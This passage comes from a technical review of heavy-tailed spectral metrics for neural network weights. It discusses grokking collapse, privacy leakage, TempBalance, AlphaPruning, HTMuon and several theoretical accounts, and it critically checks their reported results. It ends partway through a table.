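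The ranking of the shape metrics changed too. In the published models, plain power-law measures, including mean alpha, did better than truncated ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that these models had much more training, which makes a power law a more natural fit. Among 24 small BERT models, one for each combination of four widths and six depths, the truncation coefficient correctly ranked wider models above narrower ones but wrongly ranked shallower models above deeper ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of the truncated fit ranked both width and depth correctly. Shape metrics as a group did well in both tests, but the best one differed between them, so it is difficult to choose one in advance for a new kind of model.

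### Grokking and later overfitting

Studying one network over a very long training run avoids differences in architecture. Such studies usually examine grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on test data only much later. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small fully connected network on 1,000 MNIST digits for ten million updates (two million passes through the data). They used no weight decay and started with weights eight times their normal size.

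Training accuracy levelled off between 10,000 and 100,000 updates. Test accuracy rose later, peaked at about a million updates, and then fell to about 50%. Prakash and Martin call this last stage anti-grokking. The table gives α for the first two layers at each stage, and the number of "correlation traps" in the first layer.

| Updates | Test accuracy | α, first layer | α, second layer | Average α | Traps |
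|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Low | 5.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | At its peak | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 10,000,000 | About 50% | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 7.5 |

The average exponent falls throughout, while accuracy rises and then falls. The collapsed network has the lowest average α, so a lower α does not always mean a better network. In the theory, 2 is the ideal value and anything lower indicates overfitting, which fits the last row. The match at peak accuracy is less convincing. Prakash and Martin write that α is about 2 there, but their average is 2.9 and the first layer's value is 3.6.

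The threshold also gives little early warning of the collapse. Prakash and Martin report that α fell below 2 just after test accuracy had dropped, and they treat it as a secondary signal. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), an earlier and shorter workshop version of their study, had presented α as an early sign.

Their main signal is the correlation trap, an eigenvalue that remains far beyond the Marchenko–Pastur edge after a matrix's entries are shuffled, as in the test described earlier. A single huge weight is enough to produce a trap, and the first layer had a weight of −14.78 after the collapse. There were no traps at either earlier stage. The overall weight norm and three other measures from the grokking literature gave no clear sign of the collapse.

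In a control run with weight decay, test accuracy fell only slightly, yet two traps appeared in the first layer and one in the second. The second layer also averaged one trap in the runs that collapsed, so a trap in that layer does not indicate whether the loss of accuracy was large or small.

The second experiment used a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo a fixed number. These are its average accuracies at each stage:

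| Stage | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before grokking | 100 | 40 |
| Grokking | 100 | 97 |
| Anti-grokking | 100 | 68 |

Prakash and Martin describe both collapses as a return to chance, but chance would be 10% for the digits and about 1% for the addition task. The drops in accuracy are still large. In the transformer, however, α moved the other way, rising from close to 2 at the peak and reaching 3.1 in the embedding layer. An α near 3 therefore accompanied the best test accuracy in the digit experiment but the collapse in the transformer. Prakash and Martin explain that the power law covers the transformer's whole spectrum, which distorts the fit, and they recommend inspecting the histograms as well.

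They also found unusually many layers with α below 2 in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight language models from OpenAI. They suggest that such layers may harm performance in unpredictable ways, but they did not test this.

### Privacy leakage

A network that memorizes its training data may reveal it. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular record, such as a patient's, was in the training set. The best attacks require training dozens of comparison networks. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, asked whether spectral measures could identify vulnerable networks with less computation.

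They trained 44 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 44 on Volkert, a table of 58,310 records with 180 numerical features. Each set combined eleven architectures, two learning rates and two levels of weight decay. They then attacked every network with the help of 64 comparison networks and recorded two results. One is the attacker's overall success, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect attack. The other is the share of training records that the attacker identifies while wrongly accusing only one outside record in a thousand. The table gives Spearman's ρ with each, where a positive value means that networks with higher scores leak more:

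| Measure | Overall, CIFAR-10 | Overall, Volkert | Few false alarms, CIFAR-10 | Few false alarms, Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | −0.08 | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| Log α-norm | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.41 |
| Log spectral norm | −0.55 | −0.27 | −0.45 | −0.18 |
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Generalization gap | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |

Stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, predicts overall success well, but it also grows with the size of a matrix. For a random square matrix it is about a quarter of the width, so before any training it is about 128 at width 512 and 1,024 at width 4,096. Preen and Smith think it is mainly a proxy for capacity. They did not repeat the analysis within each architecture, so the 0.87 may be largely due to larger networks leaking more.

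The result for the log α-norm is more interesting because it has the same sign on both data sets when false alarms are rare. Surprisingly, lower scores, which are supposed to indicate better generalization, went with more leakage. When used to flag the most vulnerable networks, the log α-norm ranked a vulnerable network above a safe one 79% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 70% on Volkert, compared with 47% and 79% for the generalization gap.

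The same networks also provide a small test of the original claim about accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the log α-norm's correlation with test accuracy was −0.22, which is in the predicted direction but could easily be chance. On Volkert it was 0.44, a statistically significant correlation in the opposite direction. In this sweep, the measure correlated more consistently with one kind of privacy risk than with accuracy.

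## Experiments that change the spectrum on purpose

Correlations like those in the sweeps cannot show that heavy tails improve accuracy, since a setting such as dropout could affect the tails and the accuracy separately. A more direct test is to make the tails heavier on purpose and see whether test error falls. If a heavy tail is only a by-product of good training, producing one by other means should not lower test error.

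Researchers can change α by adding a penalty, altering a learning rate or rewriting the update rule, but each of these usually changes the norms and the size of the training steps too. A gain in accuracy therefore supports HT-SR only if the comparison rules out those other effects. Several methods use α only to decide how to treat each layer. Their success would show that α contains useful information about layers, but not that heavier tails improve generalization.

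### A penalty on weighted alpha

In 2023, researchers who had not worked on the original HT-SR papers tried the most literal intervention, which is to train a network to have a low weighted alpha. The method in *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks* adds

c · Σ αₗ log λ_max,ₗ

to the training loss, where c sets the strength of the penalty and α comes from the larger half of each layer's eigenvalues. Some versions fade out during training, because a constant penalty can over-regularize. The researchers also tried penalizing the stable rank, as well as a "Fréchet" term, λ_max^(−α), derived from the behaviour of the largest eigenvalue in heavy-tailed random matrices. They tested the penalties on small fully connected networks and on ResNet18. KMNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters in the same format as MNIST.

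| Penalty | Fully connected, KMNIST (%) | Fully connected, CIFAR-10 (%) | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.19 | 54.97 | 92.65 |
| Weight decay | 89.44 | 55.56 | 93.15 |
| Spectral norm | 89.27 | 55.27 | 92.78 |
| Weighted alpha | 89.60 | 55.72 | 93.04 |
| Stable rank | 89.48 | 55.82 | 93.19 |
| Fréchet | 89.64 | 55.45 | 93.07 |

The paper reports standard errors, mostly below 0.1 points, but not the number of runs. Weighted alpha did 0.16 points better than ordinary weight decay on both small networks and 0.11 points worse on ResNet18.

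Even the gains say little about heavy tails, because shrinking a layer's weights lowers this penalty without changing α.

The penalty also pushes the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, the wrong way. Shrinking λ_max lowers the logarithm but raises α, because the tail gets lighter. In a layer with 64 tail eigenvalues, α = 3 and λ_max = 10, the change in the logarithm affects the penalty about 20 times as much as the change in α, so the penalty favours a smaller λ_max. The Fréchet term instead gets smaller as λ_max grows. Both penalties improved on no regularization in all three columns, so the benefit does not seem to depend on whether the penalty favours a larger or smaller λ_max.

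Stable rank is a better test of shape because it ignores the scale of the weights. Penalizing it beat weight decay in every column, although by only 0.04 points in two. However, stable rank is low after rank collapse as well as when the tail is heavy.

### Learning rates set by each layer's exponent

Later in 2023, Martin and Mahoney were among the authors of a method that adjusts training layer by layer. Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Temperature Balancing, Layer-wise Weight Analysis, and Neural Network Training*, introduced TempBalance, the method that Hu and colleagues later combined with FARMS. It computes every layer's α once per epoch and gives layer i the learning rate

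η · [ s₁ + (s₂ − s₁)(αᵢ − α_min)/(α_max − α_min) ].

Here η is the usual learning rate, and s₁ and s₂ are normally 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose η is 0.1 and three layers have exponents of 2, 3 and 5. The layer with α = 2 gets a rate of 0.05, and the layer with α = 5 gets 0.15. The layer with α = 3 gets 0.083, because 3 is a third of the way from 2 to 5. Exponents of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.3 would give the same three rates, because each rate depends only on where the layer's exponent falls between the smallest and the largest.

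The aim is balance, not heavier tails everywhere. In the trained networks, the exponents ended up closer together, and their average moved towards 2.

Zhou and colleagues tested 12 combinations of network and image collection, with five runs of each. TempBalance beat a single learning rate for all layers every time, by 0.04 to 0.93 points. These are the results on CIFAR-100, including versions that replace α with another measure or fit it differently:

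| Method | ResNet18 (%) | ResNet34 (%) | VGG16 (%) | VGG19 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate for all layers | 78.31 | 78.98 | 74.59 | 73.26 |
| One rate, with a spectral-norm penalty | 78.65 | 79.97 | 74.80 | 74.37 |
| Rates set by α, from the larger half of the eigenvalues | 78.97 | 79.89 | 74.96 | 73.77 |
| Rates set by α, with a search for the cutoff | 78.59 | 79.13 | 74.46 | 73.36 |
| Rates set by weighted alpha | 78.67 | 78.87 | 74.42 | 73.41 |
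| Rates set by spectral norm | 78.30 | 78.92 | 74.29 | 73.04 |

In the last row, rates set by the spectral norm did slightly worse than a single rate on all four networks, which is evidence against the idea that any layer-by-layer tuning helps, whatever signal guides it. But this rule gives the highest rate to the layer with the largest norm. If heavier tails go with larger norms, it orders the layers the opposite way from α, and giving the highest rate to the layer with the smallest norm might have worked.

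How α is fitted matters just as much. With the cutoff search that Martin and Mahoney use in their own tests, the gains shrink to between −0.13 and 0.28 points. Zhou and colleagues found that this search makes training unstable. Fitting α to the larger half of the eigenvalues is more stable, but this version of α depends most on a matrix's proportions. The version that works best for setting learning rates is therefore not the one used in most of the published correlations with accuracy.

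Depth is another possible explanation. In ResNet18 and ResNet34, the exponent α starts out about equal across layers and ends up smaller in the early layers and larger in the late ones, so TempBalance mostly lowers the learning rate in early layers and raises it in late ones. Comparing TempBalance with a fixed schedule that raises the learning rate with depth would show how much α itself contributes.

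Zhou and colleagues ruled out one alternative explanation, that TempBalance helps only by limiting the very large gradients that can distort the spectrum early in training. Those gradients appeared only in the first epoch, and starting the method at epoch 2, 5 or 10 gave about the same accuracy.

Penalizing the spectral norm sometimes worked about as well as TempBalance, and it did better in three of the 12 combinations, including VGG19 on CIFAR-100, where it led by 0.60 points. Using both beat TempBalance alone in 11 of the 12, which fits Martin and Mahoney's view that scale and shape carry different information.

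TempBalance also lowered the perplexity of a small language model from 49.94 to 47.30. But Zhou and colleagues gave TempBalance an advantage in this comparison by tuning several extra settings for it, including how much of the spectrum to fit.

### Pruning shares set by the exponent

If heavy-tailed layers have learned more, removing weights from them should do more damage. *AlphaPruning* (Lu, Zhou, Mahoney and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to decide how much of each layer of a language model to prune. The method averages α over the matrices in each transformer block (a repeated group of attention and other layers) and removes fewer weights from blocks with a low average.

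The rule resembles the one in TempBalance. For three equal-sized blocks with exponents of 2, 3 and 5, it assigns scores of 0.8, 0.93 and 1.2, then rescales them to reach the overall target. If the target is to remove 70% of all weights, the blocks lose 57%, 67% and 86% of their weights, respectively.

The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for LLaMA-7B at that target. The unpruned model scores 5.68. Wanda and SparseGPT are methods for choosing which weights to remove within a layer. OWL is an earlier way of setting the shares, based on unusually large activations rather than the spectrum.

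| How the pruning shares are set | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Same share everywhere | 85.77 | 26.30 |
| Frobenius norm | 59.82 | 24.95 |
| Spectral norm | 246.84 | 29.01 |
| Weighted alpha | 27.60 | 20.02 |
| α of each matrix | 58.71 | 25.10 |
| α averaged over each block | 23.86 | 18.54 |
| OWL | 24.57 | 19.49 |

The exponent is clearly a better guide than either norm. The table lists one value per setting, with no measure of spread, but the differences from uniform pruning are large.

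OWL nevertheless achieves 99% of the improvement with Wanda and 88% with SparseGPT. Both OWL and AlphaPruning remove less from early blocks and more from late ones, so much of the benefit may come from that pattern. AlphaPruning has a clearer lead on LLaMA-13B, where its perplexity with Wanda is 14.21 and OWL's is 17.17. It also does much better on ConvNeXt image classifiers, and Lu and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' lack of unusually large activations.

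The results for individual matrices are harder to reconcile with the theory. If α measures how much a matrix has learned, each matrix's own exponent should be at least as useful as the block average, but using it instead loses more than half of the gain with Wanda and most of it with SparseGPT. The matrices in a block have different aspect ratios, which may bias comparisons between their exponents. The exponents may also be useful mainly for capturing differences between blocks at different depths.

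Lu and colleagues also reversed the rule, pruning the heavy-tailed layers more. In fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, this was worse than pruning all layers equally. But the reversed rule worked better for low-rank approximation, a form of compression that discards a matrix's smallest singular values, which makes sense because a matrix with a few dominant directions loses little when the rest are removed. A low α therefore doesn't mean a layer should be protected from every kind of compression.

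Light retraining removes most of the difference in perplexity between uniform pruning and AlphaPruning. After both versions of LLaMA-7B pruned with SparseGPT had trained on 30,000 more text samples, uniform pruning reached a perplexity of 11.21 and AlphaPruning 10.95. This reduced the gap from 7.76 to 0.26.

### Optimizers that produce heavier tails

AlphaDecay, published by Di He and colleagues in 2025, uses power-law fits to set weight decay separately for each module of a language model. Pang, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *HTMuon* that AlphaDecay achieved a perplexity 0.11 points lower than Adam's on a LLaMA model with a billion parameters. The HTMuon method instead changes the spectrum of every update.

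HTMuon modifies Muon, an optimizer used to train large models such as Kimi K2. Muon keeps a running average of the gradients for each weight matrix and sets all the singular values of this average to about 1, so the update is about equally large in every direction. Pang and colleagues argue that this amplifies noisy directions and keeps the weights from developing heavy tails.

HTMuon instead raises each singular value to a power p, usually 0.125. At that setting, singular values of 100, 1 and 0.01 become 1.78, 1 and 0.56. Setting p = 0 gives Muon, and p = 1 gives ordinary gradient descent with momentum.

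If the k-th largest singular value of the average is proportional to k^(−s), the corresponding eigenvalue of HTMuon's update is proportional to k^(−2sp), which gives the update a tail exponent of 1 + 1/(2sp). For s = 1, the exponent is 5 with HTMuon and 1.5 with ordinary momentum, so HTMuon's updates are heavy-tailed only by comparison with Muon's.

Perplexity on web text fell at every model size, but by very different amounts:

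| LLaMA model | AdamW | Muon | HTMuon | Gain over Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters | 31.85 | 28.80 | 27.88 | 0.92 |
| 135 million | 23.33 | 22.23 | 21.25 | 0.98 |
| 350 million | 16.96 | 16.81 | 16.79 | 0.02 |
| 1 billion | 15.11 | 14.33 | 14.17 | 0.16 |

The largest model used the new rule only on every fifth step because the exact version is slow. The smallest model took 2.46 hours to train with it, compared with 0.67 hours with Muon. A faster approximation, also applied every fifth step, took 0.71 hours and kept about a third of the gain.

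Pang and colleagues report no error bars, but they retrained the two smallest models on different hardware, and no perplexity changed by more than 0.08. The gains on those models are much larger than that, but the gain at 350 million parameters is only 0.02.

Tuning may account for some of the large gains. On both small models, Muon did best at the lowest of the four learning rates tried, so an even lower rate might have helped it. Pang and colleagues included lower rates for the 350-million-parameter model. Muon's best rate was then inside the range, and the gain almost vanished. Other differences between the models could also explain the smaller gain, and a wider search on the small models would help to test whether tuning was responsible.

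As intended, HTMuon lowered α in most layers. But it also consistently lowered the spectral and Frobenius norms in the LLaMA models, which is an improvement under norm-based theories. Training loss was also lower late in training, so HTMuon may simply fit the data better.

An ablation comes closer to isolating the tail by replacing the i-th largest singular value with i^(−0.25), regardless of its original size. This gave perplexities of 28.52 and 21.65 on the two smallest models, which are 0.28 and 0.58 lower than Muon's. A heavier-tailed update can therefore help even when its spectrum does not depend on the data.

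However, the fixed sequence also makes the updates smaller. For a 512 × 512 matrix, the whole update is about 0.29 times the size of Muon's at the same learning rate. These runs used a rate of 0.03, so their steps were about as large as Muon's would be at 0.009, which is just below the lowest rate tried for Muon. Matching the size of the updates would separate the effect of their shape from the effect of their size.

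*HTMuon* is not fully independent of the earlier studies. Neither Martin nor Mahoney is an author, but Yaoqing Yang of Dartmouth College is the last author on it and on the TempBalance and AlphaPruning papers.

Pang and colleagues also varied p, which shows whether ever heavier updates keep helping. These are the results for GPT-2 small and for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100:

| p | GPT-2 small, perplexity | ResNet18, accuracy (%) |
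|---|---|---|
| 0 (Muon) | 22.46 | 77.95 |
| 0.1 | 22.40 | 77.65 |
| 0.125 | 22.20 | 78.24 |
| 0.2 | 22.49 | 78.58 |
| 0.25 | 22.83 | 78.32 |

For GPT-2, only a narrow range of p helps, and the heaviest-tailed updates do worse than Muon's. For ResNet18, the best value is higher, but accuracy dips by 0.30 points at p = 0.1 before rising. That dip is about as large as the 0.29-point gain from the standard setting, so random variation between runs could account for the gain.

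## Theories of why the tail would track test performance

HT-SR began with an analogy to physics, where power laws often appear in systems that are correlated at every scale, such as those near a phase transition. Martin and Mahoney therefore take a heavy tail as a sign that a layer has learned correlations of every strength, and infer that a network with such layers should do better on new examples.

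The last step does not follow from the others. A network that memorizes random labels has also learned correlations, but they are useless on new data. The argument therefore needs a reason why useful correlations would give a heavier tail than accidental ones. It also assumes that the tail reflects the data, although noise in training and large steps can produce tails too. Finally, it does not show that α measures how much a layer has learned, or that averaging α over the layers measures the quality of the whole network.

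Three theories from 2025 and 2026 try to derive the link between the tail and test performance. Martin is an author of the first and Mahoney of the other two, so none is independent of the original work.

### A student–teacher model of one layer

In *SETOL*, Martin and Christopher Hinrichs adapt the student–teacher model, which physicists developed in the 1980s and 1990s. In its simplest form, the teacher is a fixed weight vector t that labels random inputs, and the student is another vector s trained to reproduce those labels. If both vectors have length 1 and the outputs are plain weighted sums, the student's average error is 1 − R, where R is the dot product of s and t. If the angle between the vectors is 60°, R and the error are both 0.5.

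Martin and Hinrichs replace the vectors with matrices and use a trained layer as the teacher:

1. Take the layer's N × M weight matrix W, and consider all student matrices S whose spectra have the same general shape.
2. Measure the agreement between student and teacher with the overlap matrix SᵀW/N. The square of the layer's quality is the average, over the students, of the sum of this matrix's squared entries.
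3. Rewrite the average in terms of the students' correlation matrices, keeping only the directions that belong to the tail of the spectrum.
4. Apply a known formula for such averages in very large matrices. It turns the squared quality into a sum Σ G(λᵢ) over the tail eigenvalues, where the function G depends on the shape one assumes for the tail.

A layer's quality is meant to approximate its contribution to the network's accuracy. But a student can agree perfectly with a teacher that is wrong, so the theory uses agreement among similar layers as a proxy for accuracy on real labels.

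The restriction to the tail in step 3 is a testable assumption. It implies that removing everything outside the tail directions from a network's layers would not change its test error. This is plausible because Thamm and colleagues found the clearest structure in the largest singular vectors.

Step 3 also multiplies the average by a power of the determinant of the student's correlation matrix. This factor drops out if the determinant is 1, that is, if the logarithms of the tail eigenvalues sum to zero. Martin and Hinrichs use this condition as a rule for where the tail starts. Suppose a layer's eigenvalues, suitably normalized and listed from the largest down, are 5, 2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their running products are 5, 10, 5, 1 and 0.1, so the tail consists of the first four eigenvalues, whose product is 1. A layer is "ideal" in this theory if the rule and the power-law fit put the start of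 the tail in the same place and α is close to 2.

### Why 2?

Martin and Hinrichs take the value α = 2 from observations of well-trained networks, not from the calculation, and state that their approach does not require it for the best quality. They also note that this value separates two of the universality classes, and compare it to the critical exponents that physicists find at phase boundaries.

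The determinant rule does not single out α = 2 either. The standard fit chooses α so that the average of ln(λ/x_min) over the tail equals 1/(α − 1). The logarithms of the tail eigenvalues therefore sum to zero, as the rule requires, exactly when x_min = e^(−1/(α−1)). This is about 0.37 for α = 2, but a layer with α = 4 also satisfies the rule if its tail starts at about 0.72. Whether a layer satisfies the rule depends on how the weights are normalized as well as on α. If good layers do tend to satisfy it near α = 2, that tendency in trained networks still needs an explanation.

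The derivation of the two published scores also has gaps. For a tail with α = 2, one of the models in *SETOL* gives a quality of roughly λ_max, the top eigenvalue, so a larger λ_max is better. Martin and Hinrichs connect this to α by noting that λ_max usually rises as α falls. But a larger λ_max raises weighted alpha, and lower scores are supposed to be better. The model that yields weighted alpha also covers only exponents up to 2, but by their own count 80 to 90% of the layers in large, well-trained networks have exponents between 2 and 6.

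The theory also assumes linear layers, random Gaussian inputs and layers that contribute independently. Under the last assumption, the network's quality is the product of its layers' qualities, and taking logarithms gives the familiar average over layers. Martin and Hinrichs leave out interactions between layers because they do not know how to express them. They also assume independence within each layer "purely for mathematical convenience" and have not tested that assumption.

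Martin and Hinrichs tested other parts of the theory on a three-layer network. During training, the two starting points for the tail came together as α approached 2, and accuracy began to fall after that. Very small batches or high learning rates produced correlation traps, low exponents and worse performance. When they limited which parameters could train, so that one layer had to do most of the learning, that layer's α fell below 2. They also report that the two starting points agree in many layers of large published models. These results support the determinant rule as a description of good layers, but tests on a small network of one design cannot show why α would rank large networks by accuracy.

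Martin and Hinrichs advise against using α as a regularization target during training. The easiest way to get a heavy-tailed spectrum is to make individual weights extreme, but ordinary networks do not develop heavy tails this way.

### The HTMP distribution

Hodgkinson and colleagues model an optimizer as balancing a low average loss against staying close to the distribution of starting weights. A temperature sets this balance and falls as training proceeds. They also split the network into its last layer and the features fed into it. In this model, training leads to features with a high marginal likelihood, meaning that last-layer weights drawn at random from the starting distribution would fit the labels comparatively well.

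The shape of the resulting spectrum depends on how strongly the eigenvalues repel one another. Hodgkinson and colleagues multiply the probability of a set of N eigenvalues by |λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/N) for every pair, which makes close pairs unlikely when κ is large. In a matrix without any structure, κ is about N. Structure limits the directions that the eigenvectors can take, and this weakens the repulsion. For a network with 10 outputs evaluated on 100 examples, one of the matrices they study has 1,000 rows and columns, and their formulas give these values:

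| Structure of the matrix | κ |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| Product of a pattern over examples and a pattern over outputs | 10.1 |
| A separate block for each example | 9.0 |
| Separate blocks with shared eigenvectors | 0.1 |
| Diagonal | 0 |

If κ stays finite as the matrix grows, the limiting spectrum is the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur (HTMP) distribution. Its parameters have these effects:

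- **κ** controls the shape. As κ goes to infinity, the spectrum becomes the ordinary Marchenko–Pastur curve. With the mean held fixed, a smaller κ spreads the eigenvalues out and makes the tail heavier.
- **γ** is the aspect ratio, written here as the smaller dimension divided by the larger. Squarer matrices have wider spectra.
- **β** sets the scale. The mean eigenvalue is κ/(2γβ), and beyond a certain size the density falls off as e^(−βx).

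Wilson and colleagues add a shift equal to the smallest eigenvalue, which moves the whole curve to the right.

The features and the weights have different tails in this theory. The eigenvalues of the features have a true power-law tail with exponent 1 + κ(1 − γ)/(2γ). For the weights, the density far out in the tail is proportional to

x^(κ/(2γ) + κ/2 − 1) · e^(−βx).

For γ = 0.5 and a mean eigenvalue of 1, this gives:

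| κ | Variance of the weight eigenvalues | Tail exponent of the features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Infinite | 0.5 | No tail |

The weight tail is a truncated power law, which fitted some of the layers Thamm and colleagues studied better than a plain power law did. Its α is 1 − κ(1 + γ)/(2γ), which is always below 1, whereas WeightWatcher reports exponents between 2 and 6. Those exponents would be slopes at particular points on a curve that keeps getting steeper, not parameters of this distribution. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the slope corresponds to an exponent of about 2 at an eigenvalue of 2.5 and about 4 at an eigenvalue of 4.5.

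Hodgkinson and colleagues fitted the curve to the small AlexNet at different batch sizes. They used an infinite κ for the early phases of training, and values of 5.5, 1.9 and 0.001 for the later ones. Isolated spikes required a separate term. The fits show that one parameter can reproduce the gradual change in shape, but the researchers chose κ to match each spectrum rather than predicting it from the batch size.

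The proposed mechanism, weak repulsion between eigenvalues, also conflicts with the measured gaps between singular values. With 1,000 eigenvalues and κ = 2, the repulsion exponent is 0.002, compared with 1 for an unstructured matrix, so neighbouring eigenvalues would hardly repel each other. About 9.5% of the gaps would be smaller than a tenth of the average gap, versus 0.8% under ordinary repulsion. Thamm and colleagues found gaps consistent with ordinary repulsion in all 22 trained matrices they tested. HTMP may therefore describe the overall shape of a weight spectrum well even if weak repulsion is not the cause.

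On generalization, Hodgkinson and colleagues suggest that a smaller κ reflects a stronger built-in bias and so a better model, in line with HT-SR, but they call it "premature" to link κ precisely to generalization. One of their own results points the other way. For ridge regression on n examples without label noise, and with a penalty of n^(−ℓ), they prove that the test error falls as

n^(−ℓ(2 + κ(1 − γ)/(2γ))).

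With γ = 0.5, the error falls as n^(−2.5ℓ) for κ = 1 and as n^(−4ℓ) for κ = 4. In this simple case, a lighter tail makes the error fall faster.

### A free energy for the last layer

Wilson and colleagues use the same model of training to derive a score. Let Φ be the matrix of features on the training set, W the last layer's weights and Y the matrix of labels, with one column for each of m outputs. The derivation treats classification as regression with squared error:

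1. Suppose that the last layer's weights start as independent draws from a bell curve around zero. Its precision q is the inverse of its variance, up to a constant factor.
2. Average the probability of the labels Y over all such weights. This average is the marginal likelihood of the features, and its negative logarithm is the free energy.
3. The free energy has two parts that differ between networks. One rises if fitting the labels takes large weights. The other is the log-determinant of ΦΦᵀ, which rises if the features are so flexible that they could have produced many other sets of labels.
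4. Assume that the trained network fits its labels exactly, with the smallest weights that can do so. The first part then becomes the trace of WᵀW, the sum of its eigenvalues. The second becomes the log-determinant of YᵀY minus that of WᵀW.
5. Drop the log-determinant of YᵀY, which is the same for all networks trained on the same data.

After dividing by the number of outputs, the score is

F = ½ [ qA − ln G + ln(2π/q) ],

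where A is the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues of WᵀW and G is their geometric mean. Lower is better.

Marginal likelihood can be expected to track test performance because the probability of all the labels is the product of each label's probability given the ones before it. A high marginal likelihood therefore means that the features allow good predictions of labels not yet seen. Wilson and colleagues note that earlier work found marginal likelihood to correlate with model quality, with exceptions.

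The precision q still has to come from somewhere. The value that minimizes F is q = 1/A, which gives

F = ½ [ 1 + ln 2π + ln(A/G) ].

This is the scale-free score described earlier, which compares the two means. It is lowest, at 1.42, when all the eigenvalues are equal. These are the values for the two small matrices with the same six entries from the beginning, and for the first of them with its eigenvalues multiplied by ten:

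| Eigenvalues | A | G | F at the best q | F at q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 5 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 6 and 4 | 5 | 4.90 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 90 and 10 | 50 | 30 | 1.67 | 5.02 |

The more even spectrum has the better score. Scale matters only if q is fixed in advance.

Unlike α, the free energy F uses the whole spectrum, and very small eigenvalues can affect it more than the upper tail does. In a spectrum of 1,000 equal eigenvalues, making one of them 100 times larger raises F by about 0.04, while making 100 of them 100 times smaller raises it by about 0.18. A good correlation between F and accuracy is therefore not by itself evidence about the upper tail.

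### How well the free energy ranks networks

For the image classifiers in torchvision, Wilson and colleagues set q to its best value for each network, so the score needs no data. These are its Spearman correlations with top-5 accuracy, where a good score is negative:

| Group | All networks | Within families |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, without dropout before the last layer | −0.71 | ResNet −1.00, Wide ResNet −1.00, RegNet −0.92, ConvNeXt −0.80, DenseNet −0.80, ShuffleNet −0.80, ResNeXt 0.50 |
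| With dropout before the last layer | 0.00 | MobileNet −1.00, EfficientNet 0.54, MNASNet 0.80, VGG 0.81 |
| Vision transformers | 0.14 | Swin −0.83, ViT 0.20 |

The first row clearly improves on the older measures, which had the wrong sign on those networks in the same retest. Across all 13 families, though, the free energy has the predicted sign in eight and weighted alpha has it in ten. For the older VGG, ResNet and DenseNet weights taken together, the free energy's correlation is 0.48, which has the wrong sign because of VGG.

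Wilson and colleagues suggest that dropout either breaks the division into features and weights or keeps complex correlations from forming in the last layer. For vision transformers, they conjecture that the division is too crude. Until someone tests these explanations, a user can't know beforehand whether the score will work for a new type of network.

The width of the last layer may account for some of the successes. Like α, the free energy depends on the aspect ratio even before training. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, untrained output layers with the shapes of the four DenseNets would score as follows:

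| Network | Features entering the last layer | F of a random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 1.87 |
| DenseNet169 | 1,664 | 1.61 |
| DenseNet201 | 1,920 | 1.58 |
| DenseNet161 | 2,208 | 1.55 |

The networks are in order of accuracy, so random weights would give a correlation of −1.00, compared with −0.80 for the trained ones. Another problem is that F is infinite for narrow networks. ResNet18, for example, has 512 features for 1,000 classes, so at least 488 eigenvalues of WᵀW are zero. Wilson and colleagues mention adding a small constant to every eigenvalue as one remedy, but a narrow network's score then depends heavily on that constant.

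The evidence from language models is weaker. Their vocabularies are much larger than their feature vectors, so Wilson and colleagues use a second version of the formula, based on WWᵀ. They drop terms that are equal only for networks of the same width, and they acknowledge that this version doesn't immediately allow comparisons across widths. The derivation also assumes a perfect fit to the training data, which large language models do not reach.

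The evaluation used six models from Pythia, a series of open language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and six from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series, with 2 to 397 billion. The correlation was −0.66 for Pythia on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and −0.77 for Qwen3.5 on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. With only six models, an unrelated score would correlate at least this strongly in the predicted direction about 9% and 5.1% of the time, respectively, so neither result is significant at the 5% level, even in a one-sided test. Larger models in a series are usually more accurate, so parameter count alone might rank them better.

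### Is heavier better?

To connect the score to heavy tails, Wilson and colleagues calculate the free energy of a layer whose spectrum follows the HTMP distribution. They define heaviness as h = κ/β, because raising κ or lowering β, with the other held fixed, makes large eigenvalues more common. For a fixed κ, and with the smallest eigenvalue close to zero, they prove that the free energy has a single minimum at

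h = 2γ/q.

This is the optimal value of the heaviness h, which measures scale because the mean eigenvalue of the distribution is κ/(2γβ) = h/(2γ). The theorem therefore requires the mean eigenvalue to be 1/q, the condition that already minimized F in the general formula, and does not constrain the shape of the tail.

Wilson and colleagues also point out that the optimum is 1 or 2, depending on the normalization, and that both numbers appear in earlier work on heavy tails. The coincidence means little, because they get from 1 to 2 by doubling the definition, and the earlier numbers describe exponents rather than means.

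Their second result does concern shape. Once h is at its optimum, the free energy falls steadily as κ rises. They describe a larger κ as a heavier tail, which is true if β stays fixed. At the optimum, however, β has to rise in proportion to κ, so the mean stays the same and the tail gets lighter. For γ = 0.5, the free energies at the optimum are:

| κ | Variance relative to the squared mean | Free energy |
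|---|---|---|
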